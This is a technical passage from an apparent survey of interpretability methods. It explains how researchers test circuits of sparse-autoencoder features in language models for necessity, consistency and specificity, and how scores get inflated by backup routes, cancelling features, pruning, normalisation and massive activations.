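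Researchers test a circuit's necessity, consistency and specificity separately. A circuit is necessary if ablating it removes the behaviour, consistent if largely the same features matter from one prompt to the next, and specific if ablating it harms this behaviour more than others. For example, a feature that the model needs to process any text is necessary for subject-verb agreement but not specific to it, so it doesn't explain how agreement works.

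### When either feature is enough and when the model needs both

Suppose two features each have strength 1 on "The teacher" and 0 on "The teachers". The logit difference is 2 when both are at full strength and 0 when both are off. If a researcher's circuit contains only the first feature, the results depend on how the later layers combine the two:

| How the features combine | Faithfulness | Score of the complement | Change from ablating the first feature alone | Change from restoring the first feature alone |
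|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either one is enough (OR gate) | 1 | 1 | 0 | +2 |
| The model needs both (AND gate) | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Their effects add up | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 | +1 |

For the last column, the researcher runs the model on "The teachers" and gives the first feature its strength from "The teacher".

With the OR gate, the circuit has a perfect faithfulness score, but its complement also scores 1, so the model doesn't need the circuit. With the AND gate, the complement has the ideal score of 0, which shows that the model needs the first feature, but the faithfulness score shows that this feature can't produce any of the behaviour by itself.

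In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) treat every circuit as a combination of these three cases. Suppose a two-input AND gate and a two-input OR gate both contribute to the logit difference. The smallest fully faithful circuit contains both inputs to the AND gate and one input to the OR gate. Eliminating the behaviour requires removing at least one input to the AND gate and both inputs to the OR gate. A search for the smallest circuit at a given level of faithfulness will therefore leave out backup routes whenever the faithfulness requirement allows it.

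Chen and colleagues propose searching for connections twice, first by ablating them on the original prompt and then by restoring them on the counterfactual prompt. Connections that only the first search finds belong to AND gates, those that only the second finds belong to OR gates, and those that both find have additive effects. The two searches have to be equally strict, or some additive connections will look like inputs to a gate.

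### Backup behaviour and missed causes

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) traces this problem to defining a cause as something without which the effect would not have happened. In a standard example from philosophy, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. By this definition neither rock was a cause, because without one, the other would still have broken the bottle. Philosophers call this overdetermination. In a related case, preemption, Suzy's rock breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later.

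Backup attention heads in language models are an example of preemption. The backup head is idle in the intact model, so ablating it alone changes nothing. Suppose it restores 70% of the performance lost when a researcher ablates the main head. If no other components mattered, a circuit that includes the main head but not the backup would have a faithfulness of 1, but its complement would score 0.7. A researcher can find the backup by ablating the main head and then repeating the search.

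Evidence for true overdetermination is weaker. Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated it in a large language model. When several components cause the same effect, their contributions usually add up, so each one has a measurable effect. But a node threshold can still exclude components that overlap heavily, because each has only a small effect while the others remain.

Mueller warns that some kinds of information may be more redundant than others, in which case the search would systematically miss the more redundant kinds. Testing every combination of components is impractical, so he recommends restoring or injecting activations as well as ablating them, and using more varied prompts. For example, a feature for geographical terms and a feature for political terms may both promote the names of countries. They look interchangeable on prompts that contain both kinds of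 terms, but other prompts would distinguish them.

A feature can also matter to the mechanism without having much effect on the final logits. In Pythia-70M, Marks and colleagues found a circuit for continuing numbered lists that included an attention feature in layer 3 with no incoming connections. This feature promotes the next item in a sequence, but the circuit didn't show how the model recognised the sequence. Mueller repeated the search, this time looking for what affected the strength of that feature instead of the logit difference. He found features for particular numbers in layer 0, for sequences of numbers in any order in layer 1, and for increasing sequences in layer 2. Including every local influence would make a circuit too large to read, so he suggests keeping only those that explain the most.

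### Necessity compared with random ablations

Ablating any large set of nodes does some damage, so researchers need a control. Li and Subramani included one in their study of two-digit addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification (IOI), a multiple-choice task about the colours of objects, and two sets of school science questions. They used five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families.

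For each of 1,000 training prompts per task, they ranked the nodes and kept the top 10%. The task's circuit consisted of the nodes that made this cut on at least half the prompts. They then set the whole circuit to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new prompts. For the control, they set a random sample of nodes from outside the circuit to zero, with the same number of nodes and the same mix of attention heads and MLP blocks. Their measure of necessity is

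necessity = (accuracy with the control ablated − accuracy with the circuit ablated) / accuracy of the intact model

If the model answers 80% of the prompts correctly when intact, 70% with the control ablated, and 20% with the circuit ablated, necessity is (0.70 − 0.20) / 0.80 = 0.625. A score of 0 means ablating the circuit lowers accuracy no more than ablating a random set of the same size.

The necessity of circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks depended heavily on the ranking method, averaging 0.56 with integrated gradients and 0.11 with RelP. For circuits of neurons, the averages were 0.49 and 0.50.

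Li and Subramani repeated the experiment with SAE features in Gemma-2-2B, using one residual-stream SAE per layer. Necessity was between 0.57 and 0.75 on four of the six tasks, compared with 0.61 to 1.03 for neurons. It was near zero for Boolean logic, where the intact model answered only about half of the true-or-false questions correctly and so had little accuracy to lose. It was also near zero for IOI, although the intact model answered every prompt correctly.

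The IOI result shows how a circuit built from shared features can miss the mechanism. When Li and Subramani ablated the 256 features common to at least half the prompts, accuracy stayed at 100%. But ablating the top 10% of features for each individual prompt lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20. They conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that identify the correct name differ from prompt to prompt.

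Two details of the SAE experiment could bias these scores in opposite directions. The researchers held the SAE error terms at their clean values, and at one layer the errors contained 53% of the variance, so some of the ablated information may have survived and made the features look less necessary. The control may also be too weak. A feature was eligible for the control if it had received a score on at least one of the 1,000 training prompts, so many control features may be off on a given test prompt, and setting those to zero does nothing. A fairer control would match the selected features' average strength and how often they are active, as well as their number.

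### Consistency from one prompt to the next

To measure consistency, Li and Subramani calculated how much of each prompt's own circuit also belonged to the task's circuit:

reuse = average over prompts of (nodes in both circuits / nodes in the prompt's circuit)

Across the five models, median reuse with integrated gradients was 88.6% for circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks, compared with 3.9% for neuron circuits. In Gemma-2-2B, average reuse was 17.3% for SAE features and 9.4% for neurons, while circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks reached at least 91% on every task.

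Most of the features' advantage over neurons comes from addition, where reuse was 41% for features and 4% for neurons. On the other five tasks, reuse averaged about 12.6% for features and 10.5% for neurons. On the three tasks with the highest reuse, SAEs with four times as many features gave about the same reuse on two and slightly less on the third.

The model could use the same mechanism on different prompts even if feature reuse is low. The top 10% is roughly 1,000 to 3,000 features per prompt, many of which may have tiny effects. Features for individual words should also vary with the words in the prompt. It would be more informative to compare only the few strongest features on each prompt.

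Researchers ran this kind of check on Gemma-2-2B with a spelling task. The prompts gave a few words with their first letters, then asked for the first letter of a word beginning with "E", such as "Elephant". They measured the logit for "E" minus the average logit for the other 25 letters, and scored the features of one SAE on the layer 5 residual stream by multiplying each feature's strength by its slope. Over 5,000 prompts, two features had average scores about ten times as high as any other, so a small circuit for this task would probably contain just those two.

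On about 20% of the prompts, however, the highest-scoring feature was neither of the two, as on a prompt with the token "Env". If all prompts had equal gaps, and the two-feature circuit recovered the whole gap on the other 80% and none of it on these, its faithfulness would be 0.80. A circuit that recovered 80% of the gap on every prompt would get the same score, so readers could not tell from the score alone that the two-feature circuit was missing the main feature on one prompt in five.

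The missing features were also hard to find by their directions. Only 6% of them had a cosine similarity above 0.025 with either main feature, compared with nearly a quarter of all features in the dictionary. The missing features may be backups that take over when the main features don't contribute. They may also result from feature absorption, in which a general feature such as "starts with E" stays off on certain words because more specific features for those words already include that information.

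Measuring how strongly the two main features activate on the failed prompts would help separate these explanations. If the features are off, absorption is more plausible. If they are on but have little effect, the next step would be to examine what the later layers do with them. The study covered only one task and one SAE, and the researchers inferred the two-feature circuit from attribution scores instead of building it and measuring its faithfulness.

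### Specificity to the task

A circuit can be necessary and consistent because it contains parts that the model needs for everything. Li and Subramani test for this by ablating the circuits of other tasks:

specificity gap = drop in accuracy from ablating the task's own circuit − average drop from ablating the other tasks' circuits

Suppose accuracy on addition falls by 70 percentage points when the researcher ablates the addition circuit, and by an average of 30 points when they ablate each of the other five tasks' circuits. The gap is 40 points. A gap of zero would mean the addition circuit is no more important to addition than the circuits for unrelated tasks are.

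For circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks, the average gap was 0.7 points with integrated gradients and 5.4 with RelP, compared with 29.4 and 26.8 points for circuits of neurons. The coarser circuits overlap heavily between tasks. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of them whole MLP blocks. The other three were attention heads, one of which mainly attended to the marker at the start of the text.

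The features in Gemma-2-2B were about as specific as neurons. Li and Subramani expressed these gaps as a share of each task's original accuracy, and the average was 28.3% for features, 29.7% for neurons and −0.2% for attention heads and MLP blocks. IOI and Boolean logic had no gap for any kind of node, so features averaged about 42% on the other four tasks. Ablating a task's own feature circuit removed all accuracy on addition and 55% to 72% of the accuracy on the three multiple-choice tasks. Ablating another task's circuit still removed 26% to 31% on these four tasks, so the feature circuits also contain, or at least disrupt, some general-purpose components.

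These results suggest that SAE features don't solve the consistency problem and are no more specific than neurons, though they achieved similar results with about a tenth as many nodes. The evidence is preliminary because it covers features in only one model.

The gap also depends on the choice of other tasks. Addition prompts contain digits and a plus sign, which IOI prompts lack, so a feature that detects the plus sign could make the addition circuit look specific without taking part in the calculation. Tasks that use the same text give a more demanding test. Marks and colleagues ran such a test on biographies of professors and nurses, where ablating the gender features had to leave the information about profession intact. For subject-verb agreement, a researcher could ablate the circuit and check whether the model still predicts other properties of the same sentences, such as the tense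 of the verb.

### Statistical tests of published circuits

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) presents statistical tests of how well a circuit fits the ideal. In the equivalence test, the circuit and the intact model should each score higher than the other on about half the prompts, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points. In the independence test, the scores of the circuit's complement should be statistically independent of the intact model's scores. In the minimality test, removing any connection in the circuit should matter more than removing a connection from a random path added to the circuit.

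They applied the tests to six circuits made of connections between attention heads and MLP blocks. Two came from small transformers compiled from known programs, and other researchers had found the remaining four in trained models:

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | Fail | Pass | Pass |
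| Naming arguments in Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Completing a date range with a later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The equivalence test measures how often the circuit outscores the intact model, not by how much. A circuit whose logit difference is always 1% below the intact model's would fail, even though most researchers would consider it excellent. Conversely, a circuit with large errors could pass if they went equally often in each direction. Passing the equivalence or independence test also means only that the test didn't detect a difference, and Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often the tests miss a real one.

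They therefore added two less strict tests that compare a circuit with 100 random ones. To pass, a circuit has to be significantly better than 90% of random circuits, which means beating at least 96 of the 100. In the sufficiency test, the IOI and date-range circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. The other two circuits from trained models were more faithful than random circuits containing 30% of the connections.

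The result of the necessity test depended on the choice of control. Ablating each of the four circuits did more damage than ablating random sets of the same size drawn from outside that circuit. But the Python circuit no longer passed the test when the random sets were drawn from the whole model, and so could include parts of the circuit.

Ablating only the IOI or date-range circuit with counterfactual values did more damage than ablating the entire model that way. This didn't happen with zero ablation. Ablating everything may do less damage because the model then answers the counterfactual prompt coherently, while ablating only the circuit leaves it with a mixture of two prompts. Shi and colleagues conclude that damage from ablation is not enough to judge a circuit, particularly with counterfactual values.

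Removing about half of the connections in the date-range circuit and 20% of those in the IOI circuit had little effect on faithfulness, so both circuits failed the minimality test.

### Different circuits and different mechanisms

When two searches find different circuits for the same behaviour, the difference may come from the search methods rather than from two mechanisms in the model. Li and Subramani used integrated gradients and RelP to find circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks. The two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by only 23% (shared nodes divided by all nodes in either circuit), while the circuits that integrated gradients found for two *different* tasks overlapped by 56%.

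*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests the inference directly with a copying task. The model receives a series of unrelated words, some other words, and then the start of the first series again, and has to predict the next word. The researchers drew the words from four frequency ranges, from rare to common, and from a mixture of all four. They extracted three circuits for each of these five conditions in each of five Pythia models, for a total of 75.

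In the largest model, Pythia-1.4B, circuits from different conditions overlapped by about 37% on average, and circuits from new samples of the same condition overlapped by only about 39%. Nearly all of the difference between conditions therefore came from the instability of the search, so the 37% overlap is weak evidence of separate mechanisms for rare and common words. Across the five models, a circuit was 99% to 102% as accurate on test prompts from another sample of the same condition as on prompts from its own sample.

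The circuits also worked across frequencies. The researchers started with the connections common to all five conditions and added the further connections found for one condition. In Pythia-1.4B, the added connections raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on prompts from that condition and by 73.3 points on prompts from the other four. The second gain was 97% of the first, so the added connections were almost entirely general-purpose. Connections that appeared in at least three conditions together recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model above 70 million parameters.

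Ablating any of the 75 circuits reduced accuracy to 0.44% or less. If two circuits had been complete, separate alternatives, as in the OR case, ablating one should have left the other working. The circuits therefore probably share some necessary connections, while others are interchangeable.

To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules. One cue required the model to copy a word from the prompt, and another required it to use a memorised table. In six models, separate ablations confirmed that the copying rule depended on attention and the table rule on the MLPs. The extra connections for one rule did not help with the other. Circuits for the two rules overlapped by 21%, compared with 79% for repeated searches on the same rule.

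A smaller replication on subject-verb agreement gave a similar result. Circuits found with rare, medium and common nouns differed, but each circuit's extra connections helped 94% to 99% as much on the other noun frequencies as on its own. The advantage on a circuit's own frequency was statistically significant in only one of the five models, where it was 1.9 percentage points. These circuits consist of connections between whole components, and the paper leaves open whether circuits of SAE features behave the same way. A single attention head could use different features for rare and common nouns without any change in the connections.

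### Which tests to run

For a circuit of SAE features, these tests cover sufficiency, necessity, consistency and specificity:

| Test | If the circuit passes | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate the complement on new prompts, with two different ablation values | The features are sufficient under both conditions | The score depends on the prompts or on the values written into the other nodes |
| Ablate the circuit and keep the complement | No other route produces much of the behaviour | The complement contains a redundant or backup route |
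| Compare this damage with that from random features of similar strength and frequency | The damage is greater than an ablation of this size would normally cause | The drop may be general disruption |
| Restore rejected features one at a time on the counterfactual prompt | They have little effect, so the search probably missed few alternatives | The search missed features that can produce the behaviour |
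| Score each prompt separately and list its strongest features | The same features explain most prompts | The average combines different mechanisms, or the dictionary uses different features for different words |
| Ablate the circuit and measure other tasks on similar text | The features matter mainly for this behaviour | The circuit contains general machinery |
| Repeat the search on new prompts and exchange the test sets | The circuits are interchangeable, even if their members differ | The prompts may call for different mechanisms |

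The comparison with random features takes little compute for small models. With 100 random sets and 40 test prompts, it takes 4,000 forward passes. Restoring 10,000 rejected features one at a time on the same prompts takes 400,000, because each feature needs its own pass on every prompt. A researcher may therefore prefer to estimate the effects with attribution patching and restore only the features with the largest estimates.

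If the circuit and its complement both score near 1, the selected features are enough to produce the behaviour, but this doesn't show that the model depends on them. The next step is to ablate the circuit, search the complement for the features that now produce the behaviour, and add them to the circuit. If the enlarged circuit's complement scores near 0, the circuit probably includes the model's backup route to the behaviour. The enlarged circuit may be no more faithful than the original, so it can look worse on a plot of faithfulness against circuit size even though it explains the behaviour more completely.

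## High scores from features the model does not rely on

A circuit can score well because the features it leaves out cancel one another when researchers ablate them together. The intact model may depend heavily on those features, so a small circuit with a perfect score can omit much of the computation. Searches that optimise the score directly, such as those using trained masks, are especially likely to find such circuits. The clearest evidence comes from transformers pruned without SAEs, but cancellation also distorts the rankings used to choose SAE features.

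### A perfect score from one feature in three

Suppose three features together raise a model's logit difference from a baseline of 0 to 3. Feature a adds 3, b adds 4 and c subtracts 4. Keeping only a leaves the logit difference at 3, so faithfulness is 3/3 = 1, which is ideal. Keeping only b and c gives 4 − 4 = 0, so completeness is 0, which is also ideal.

But removing only b from the intact model lowers the logit difference to −1, making the wrong verb more likely than the correct one. Removing only c raises the difference to 7. The circuit leaves out both b and c, the two features with the largest individual effects.

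Whether a search finds this circuit depends on how it ranks features:

| Order of entry | One feature | Two features | Three features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute effect, b before c | 1.33 | 0 | 1 |
| Absolute effect, c before b | −1.33 | 0 | 1 |
| Signed effect (b, a, c) | 1.33 | 2.33 | 1 |

All three curves are jagged. A mask trained to match the intact model with as few features as possible keeps only a and gets a perfect score. On a plot of faithfulness against circuit size, the mask clearly does best, although only the rankings by absolute effect put b and c first.

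If b and c cancel on every possible prompt, the one-feature circuit can leave out both without ever changing the output, though the explanation still omits something the model computes. If c suppresses b only in certain sentences, the circuit will fail on the others. A score computed with both features ablated is the same in either case.

Real complements contain thousands of features, which gives a search many more ways to reach the right total. Even 20 features have more than a million subsets, and some subset will usually come close to any total within their range. The faithfulness formula also averages over prompts before dividing, so a search that optimises it has to match only one number. Requiring a match on each prompt separately makes the search harder, and testing on new prompts exposes matches that arose by chance. Neither check detects a cancellation that holds for every prompt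 built on the template.

Small circuits in real models can score very well on both tests. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) searched for circuits of up to 50 neurons on 16 prompts written in the style of children's stories. The median circuit needed 12 neurons to reach a faithfulness of 0.95. Ablating 20-neuron circuits typically cut the probability of the right word to 12% of its original value, while ablating 11 random neurons on one prompt hardly changed it. This is good evidence that these neurons matter, but feature a would pass the same two tests.

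### Pruning weight-sparse transformers

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* uses trained masks to find circuits. The circuits' nodes are single neurons, single attention channels, and the points where a block reads from or writes to one dimension of the residual stream. None of them are SAE features. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, so each node has few connections.

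For each task, the researchers trained a mask to find the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, or a typical probability of 86% for the right answer. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. Ablating the circuits severely damaged the model's performance. At every level of loss, the masks found much smaller circuits than ranking by attribution did. Cancellation would also produce these smaller circuits, which the paper presents as an advantage.

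In 2026, a researcher repeated the main experiments on simple English stories instead of Python code. Sparse models again usually had smaller circuits, and the circuits looked interpretable. The researcher then tested whether the circuits matched what the model does.

One test used a nonsensical task. The ordinary task is to continue a phrase such as "when Leo smiled," with "he" or "she", depending on the name. In the altered version, the right answer was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. No model trained on stories would do this, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that chose the required word more than 95% of the time. The ordinary task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss. The difference is somewhat reassuring, but 30 nodes is still few for a behaviour the model doesn't have. Earlier work on images similarly found that masks could extract good performance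 even from networks with random weights.

Other circuits solved the real task by a method unavailable to the intact model. In one pronoun circuit, all the attention nodes belonged to a single head, which in the intact model attends strongly from the last token to the name. The circuit contained none of the nodes that direct attention, so the head attended equally to every token. The circuit still worked because its nodes for carrying information were active almost only on names. It therefore shows which information the head moves, but not how the model finds that information.

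Some nodes also had different roles in the pruned and intact models. In a circuit for choosing between "him" and "her", one node had negative values on female names and stayed near zero otherwise, but in the intact model it had positive values on male names. Another node distinguished questions from statements in the pruned model but not in the intact one. A researcher who labelled these nodes from their activity in the circuit would misdescribe what they do in the intact model.

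The most direct evidence of a wrong mechanism came from a simplified indirect object identification task. In a prompt such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", the next word should be "him", referring to the first name. Every prompt used for pruning had one male and one female name, so a circuit could predict the pronoun from the first name's gender or use the shortcut of predicting the opposite of the second name's gender.

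The researcher pruned the same model 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. On prompts with two names of the same gender, the intact model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%, counting only "him" and "her". Many of the circuits from those 77 runs gave the right pronoun almost no probability, as the shortcut would. The intact model can't have relied on the shortcut alone, because it would then have failed on these prompts too.

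*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) calls it circuit non-uniqueness when two different circuits both stay within a small tolerance of the model's accuracy. It may be harmless for circuits to contain different parts, since the circuits in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* worked on each other's prompts. The pruned circuits are more serious because they give opposite answers on prompts the model handles well.

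The researcher tuned the pruning settings only once for each model and task, so the 100 runs are not fully independent. The replication also mostly used zero ablation, which gave smaller circuits. In hindsight, the researcher thought mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits, with about 100 more nodes for the pronoun task. The criticism is of the pruning method, and whether training with sparse weights makes models easier to understand remains an open question.

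### How normalisation can inflate a score

A transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of its length before computing the logits. If ablation removes most of the stream, this layer normalisation can amplify a weak signal that remains.

Suppose the residual stream in the intact model has length 10 and a component of 3 along the direction that separates "is" from "are". Suppose also that the logit difference is 10 times this component divided by the length, which gives 10 × 3/10 = 3. A circuit preserves a third of the signal, so the component falls to 1, but the length falls to 2. The logit difference is now 10 × 1/2 = 5. If the baseline logit difference is 0, faithfulness is 5/3 = 1.67. If the researcher instead divides by the original length of 10, the logit difference is 1 and faithfulness is 0.33, which matches the share of the signal that the circuit preserves.

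The replication found this effect in practice. The residual stream had a smaller norm in the pruned model, so normalisation multiplied it by a larger factor. When the researcher fixed these factors at their values in the intact model, circuits needed many more nodes to reach the same loss.

Freezing the normalisation factors had mixed effects on the shortcut. Circuits pruned with frozen factors did better on same-gender prompts in the larger of two models but worse in the smaller one, which surprised the researcher. Freezing therefore removes one way to inflate a score but doesn't ensure that the search finds the right mechanism. It also gives the circuit a value from the intact run at every normalisation step, and it hides the effect of any feature that works by changing the length of the residual stream.

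The original paper also rescaled the logits. After pruning, the researchers fitted a scale and a shift to the final logits because the circuits' probabilities were often poorly calibrated. They say it is unclear whether this is principled in general. Doubling the logits doubles the logit difference, so a circuit with half the intact model's logit difference can get a perfect faithfulness score after such a step.

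The choice of ablation probably affects how much normalisation inflates the scores of SAE circuits. Replacing feature activations with their means keeps the residual stream near its usual norm, while setting them to zero can shrink it considerably. Comparing the score with and without frozen normalisation factors takes little extra work and would show how much of the score depends on rescaling.

### Is attribution safer than optimisation?

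The researcher behind the replication conjectured that attribution graphs would be more faithful than the pruned circuits, because the procedure for trimming the graphs doesn't optimise the model's loss directly, and asked for someone to check this. The three-feature example gives the conjecture some support. Attribution scores each feature by its own effect, so it ranks b and c first, whereas optimising a mask favours leaving them out.

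Attribution doesn't remove the risk, because researchers still choose the ranking method, ablation value and threshold partly by looking at faithfulness. This also optimises faithfulness, but more slowly.

No published study appears to have run a nonsense task on circuits of SAE features, whether chosen by attribution or by a mask. Li and Subramani's tests of necessity, consistency and specificity are the nearest evidence, but they don't measure how easily the search could have found a circuit for a behaviour that doesn't exist.

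Trained masks can find circuits that reflect what the full model relies on. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) trained masks over the connections between components on four tasks, then ablated connections one at a time in both the circuit and the full model. Every connection that mattered in the full model also mattered in the circuit, and its effects in the two were almost proportional. Some connections had a small effect in the circuit but none in the full model. The paper attributes this to missing backup components, which would make the circuit more sensitive to ablation. The result may not extend to masks over an SAE dictionary, because individual features allow far more combinations than connections between whole components.

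### Massive activations and cancelling SAE features

Ranking by individual effect also has a weakness, because the cancellation may come from the SAE rather than the model. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) traces this to unusually large values that models produce in a few dimensions at a few tokens. These values help create attention sinks, which are tokens that attract attention regardless of their content. The values are so large that 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of the ten models tested lies along a single direction.

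An SAE can reconstruct that direction in many ways. Suppose the activation is (12, 0), with the large signal in the first dimension. One SAE might use a single feature with direction (1, 0) and strength 12. Another might use two features with directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each with strength 10:

10 × (0.6, 0.8) + 10 × (0.6, −0.8) = (12, 0)

The two features cancel in the second dimension. If a researcher removes the first feature, the reconstruction becomes (6, −8). This halves the large signal and puts −8 in a dimension where the model's activation was zero. The resulting damage makes the feature look important, but much of it may come from the −8, which reflects how this SAE divided up the activation.

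Delisle and Tan found signs of this in SAEs trained from different random starting points. They ranked features by how much setting each one to zero raised prediction loss on ordinary text. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 highest-ranked features had no close match in another SAE trained on the same data, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. If the model relied on the highest-ranked features, we would expect them to reappear more often than the rest.

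To find the source of the damage, they split each feature's contribution into a part along the dominant direction and a part outside it. In Qwen-2.5-7B, removing these parts from the top 50 features raised the loss as follows:

| Removal | Whole contribution | Part along the dominant direction | Part outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature at a time, effects added up | 5.50 | 0.28 | 5.07 |
| All 50 together | 5.65 | 4.43 | 1.98 |

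When they removed features individually, nearly all the damage came from the part outside the dominant direction. When they removed all 50, that part did much less damage and losing the dominant direction did more. This is what one would expect if the outside parts mostly cancel. (The two rows used different numerical precision because the joint test overflowed in the original format.)

Delisle and Tan also measured cancellation directly in a larger group of features that align with the dominant direction. They added up the squared lengths of the features' outside parts and divided the total by the squared length of the sum of those parts. The ratio was 457 in Qwen-2.5-7B and about 2 in Gemma-2-9B, compared with just under 1 for random sets of features. The large ablation effects are therefore consistent with broken cancellation, but the experiments don't prove that it accounts for all the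 damage, because the outside parts could also contain information the model uses.

The severity of the problem depends heavily on the type of SAE. It was severe in several models with TopK SAEs, which limit how many features can be active but not how strong they are. Representing (12, 0) with two features takes a total strength of 20, compared with 12 for one feature, so a penalty on strength favours using one. With such a penalty, 95% to 100% of the top 50 features reappeared in every model tested.

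Gradient methods didn't solve the problem. In GPT-2, only 7% of the top 50 features reappeared when ranked by integrated gradients, compared with 5.5% when ranked by zero ablation. Gemma-2-2B looked unaffected under zero ablation, with 87% reappearing, but only 34% did with integrated gradients.

These rankings used prediction loss on ordinary text, so they don't show that published agreement circuits contain the same artefacts. Counterfactual pairs offer some protection, because a feature that reconstructs an attention sink should have nearly the same strength on both prompts. The Pythia-70M SAEs of Marks and colleagues were also trained with a penalty on feature strength. However, massive activations could explain the uninterpretable start-of-text features in their Gemma-2-2B circuits.

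Delisle and Tan tested their rankings on subject-verb agreement. They selected five of the top 50 features in each ranking and patched them to switch the model's preference between "is" and "are". To succeed, patching the same features also had to leave the preference unchanged when only a noun other than the subject changed. The standard ranking never succeeded in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen-2.5-7B. After they excluded the artefacts, which were features aligned with the dominant direction, the success rate rose to 9.0%, 31.9% and 4.2% respectively. In Gemma-2-2B, it was about 64% with either ranking.

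Excluding the aligned features requires no new training and removed less than 4% of active features from the ranking. Researchers can also "bypass" the dominant direction by removing it from the activation, training the SAE on what remains and adding the direction back afterwards. In models where the highest-ranked features had been unusually unstable, bypass raised the share of highest-ranked features that reappeared from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%.

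Faithfulness tests normally ablate everything outside the circuit, so dropping these features from the ranking would lead the test to ablate them and disturb the attention sinks. A researcher could instead keep them intact in every run, including the baseline. The score would then apply to the chosen features only when the dominant direction is working, just as a score computed with clean error terms applies only when those terms are present.

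### Ablating part of the complement

The usual test ablates the whole complement at once. If its features really don't matter, ablating only some of them should also leave the output unchanged. In the three-feature example, the complement contains b and c, and there are four possible combinations:

| Features ablated | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| Neither | 3 |
| b and c | 3 |
| b only | −1 |
| c only | 7 |

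The first two rows show the intact model and the usual faithfulness test, and the other two show that b and c cancel. Partially ablating b and c can produce any output from −1 to 7.

If the researcher ablates each feature with a probability of one half, the four outcomes are equally likely and their mean is exactly 3, so a faithfulness score based on the mean would again be perfect. The researcher has to measure each run's distance from the intact model before averaging, which gives (0 + 0 + 4 + 4)/4 = 2, or two thirds of the gap.

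*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) uses random partial ablation to train a method that divides a model's weights, rather than its activations, into simple parts. For each input, a small network estimates each part's importance from 0 to 1. The method then multiplies each part by a random number between its estimated importance and 1, so a part with an importance of 1 stays intact and a part with an importance of 0 can take any strength from zero to full.

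Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, add an adversary that looks for the most damaging permitted combination. They argue that if two parts cancel, so that removing both is harmless but removing only one is not, both should count as important. They think circuits from earlier mask-training methods are unlikely to pass this test, but they report no experiment on it.

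The method was applied to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. The model's prediction loss was 2.71 when intact, 2.84 under random partial ablation, and 2.94 when every part with zero estimated importance was completely ablated. Random ablation therefore did less damage on average. This is plausible because it leaves unimportant parts at half strength on average, and the method trains against this kind of ablation. Random ablation is better at revealing cancellation, but a low average loss under it doesn't prove that the test is stricter.

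The adversary's results depended heavily on how long it searched:

| Optimisation steps | KL divergence from the intact model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

After 320 steps, the output had almost nothing in common with the original, even though the adversary could reduce only what the method had rated less than fully important. Bushnaq and colleagues think better decompositions could withstand more, but they don't consider complete robustness desirable, because an adversary can combine many tiny effects that would almost never line up otherwise.

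Suppose, for example, that 10,000 features lie outside a circuit, with half contributing +0.001 each to the logit difference and half −0.001. Ablating all of them changes nothing, and ablating a random half typically shifts the logit difference by about 0.05, which is negligible if the difference is 3. But an adversary that ablates only the positive ones lowers it by 5 and reverses the answer. By contrast, when the complement contains b and c, random ablation shifts the output by 4 half of the time. Random ablation therefore distinguishes a few large cancelling effects from many small ones, while an unrestricted adversary does not.

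Bushnaq and colleagues reduce this problem in their evaluation by making the adversary choose one combination for a whole batch of prompts. If the small contributions change sign from prompt to prompt, no fixed combination can exploit them all. Random ablation has the opposite risk, since it can miss a failure that requires one particular combination of many features.

For SAE features, the researcher could set every feature outside the circuit to a random value between its normal value and its mean. Twenty draws at each of 20 circuit sizes, with 40 test prompts, would take 16,000 forward passes instead of 800. The cancelling features that reconstruct massive activations would need separate treatment, because partial ablation would break their cancellation. A circuit would then have to include them to pass the test, even if another SAE of the same model had no such features.

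A circuit's score can also change sharply when researchers change how they ablate everything outside it. *CircuitKIT* (2026) reports a circuit for refusing harmful requests that recovered 85% of the behaviour under patching. When the researchers ablated everything else outright, their measure of refusal fell to −1.55, which means the model leaned towards complying, a reversal that a score clipped at 0 would have hidden.

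### Controls for the search and the mechanism

Running a feature search on a nonsense task shows what the search can find when the model has no mechanism for the task. For subject-verb agreement, a researcher could keep the prompts but make "of" the correct answer after singular subjects and "blue" the correct answer after plural ones, then run the same selection method with the same SAEs and ablation. If the nonsense circuit needs 100 features and the real one needs 90, the small size of the real circuit is little evidence that the model relies on those features.

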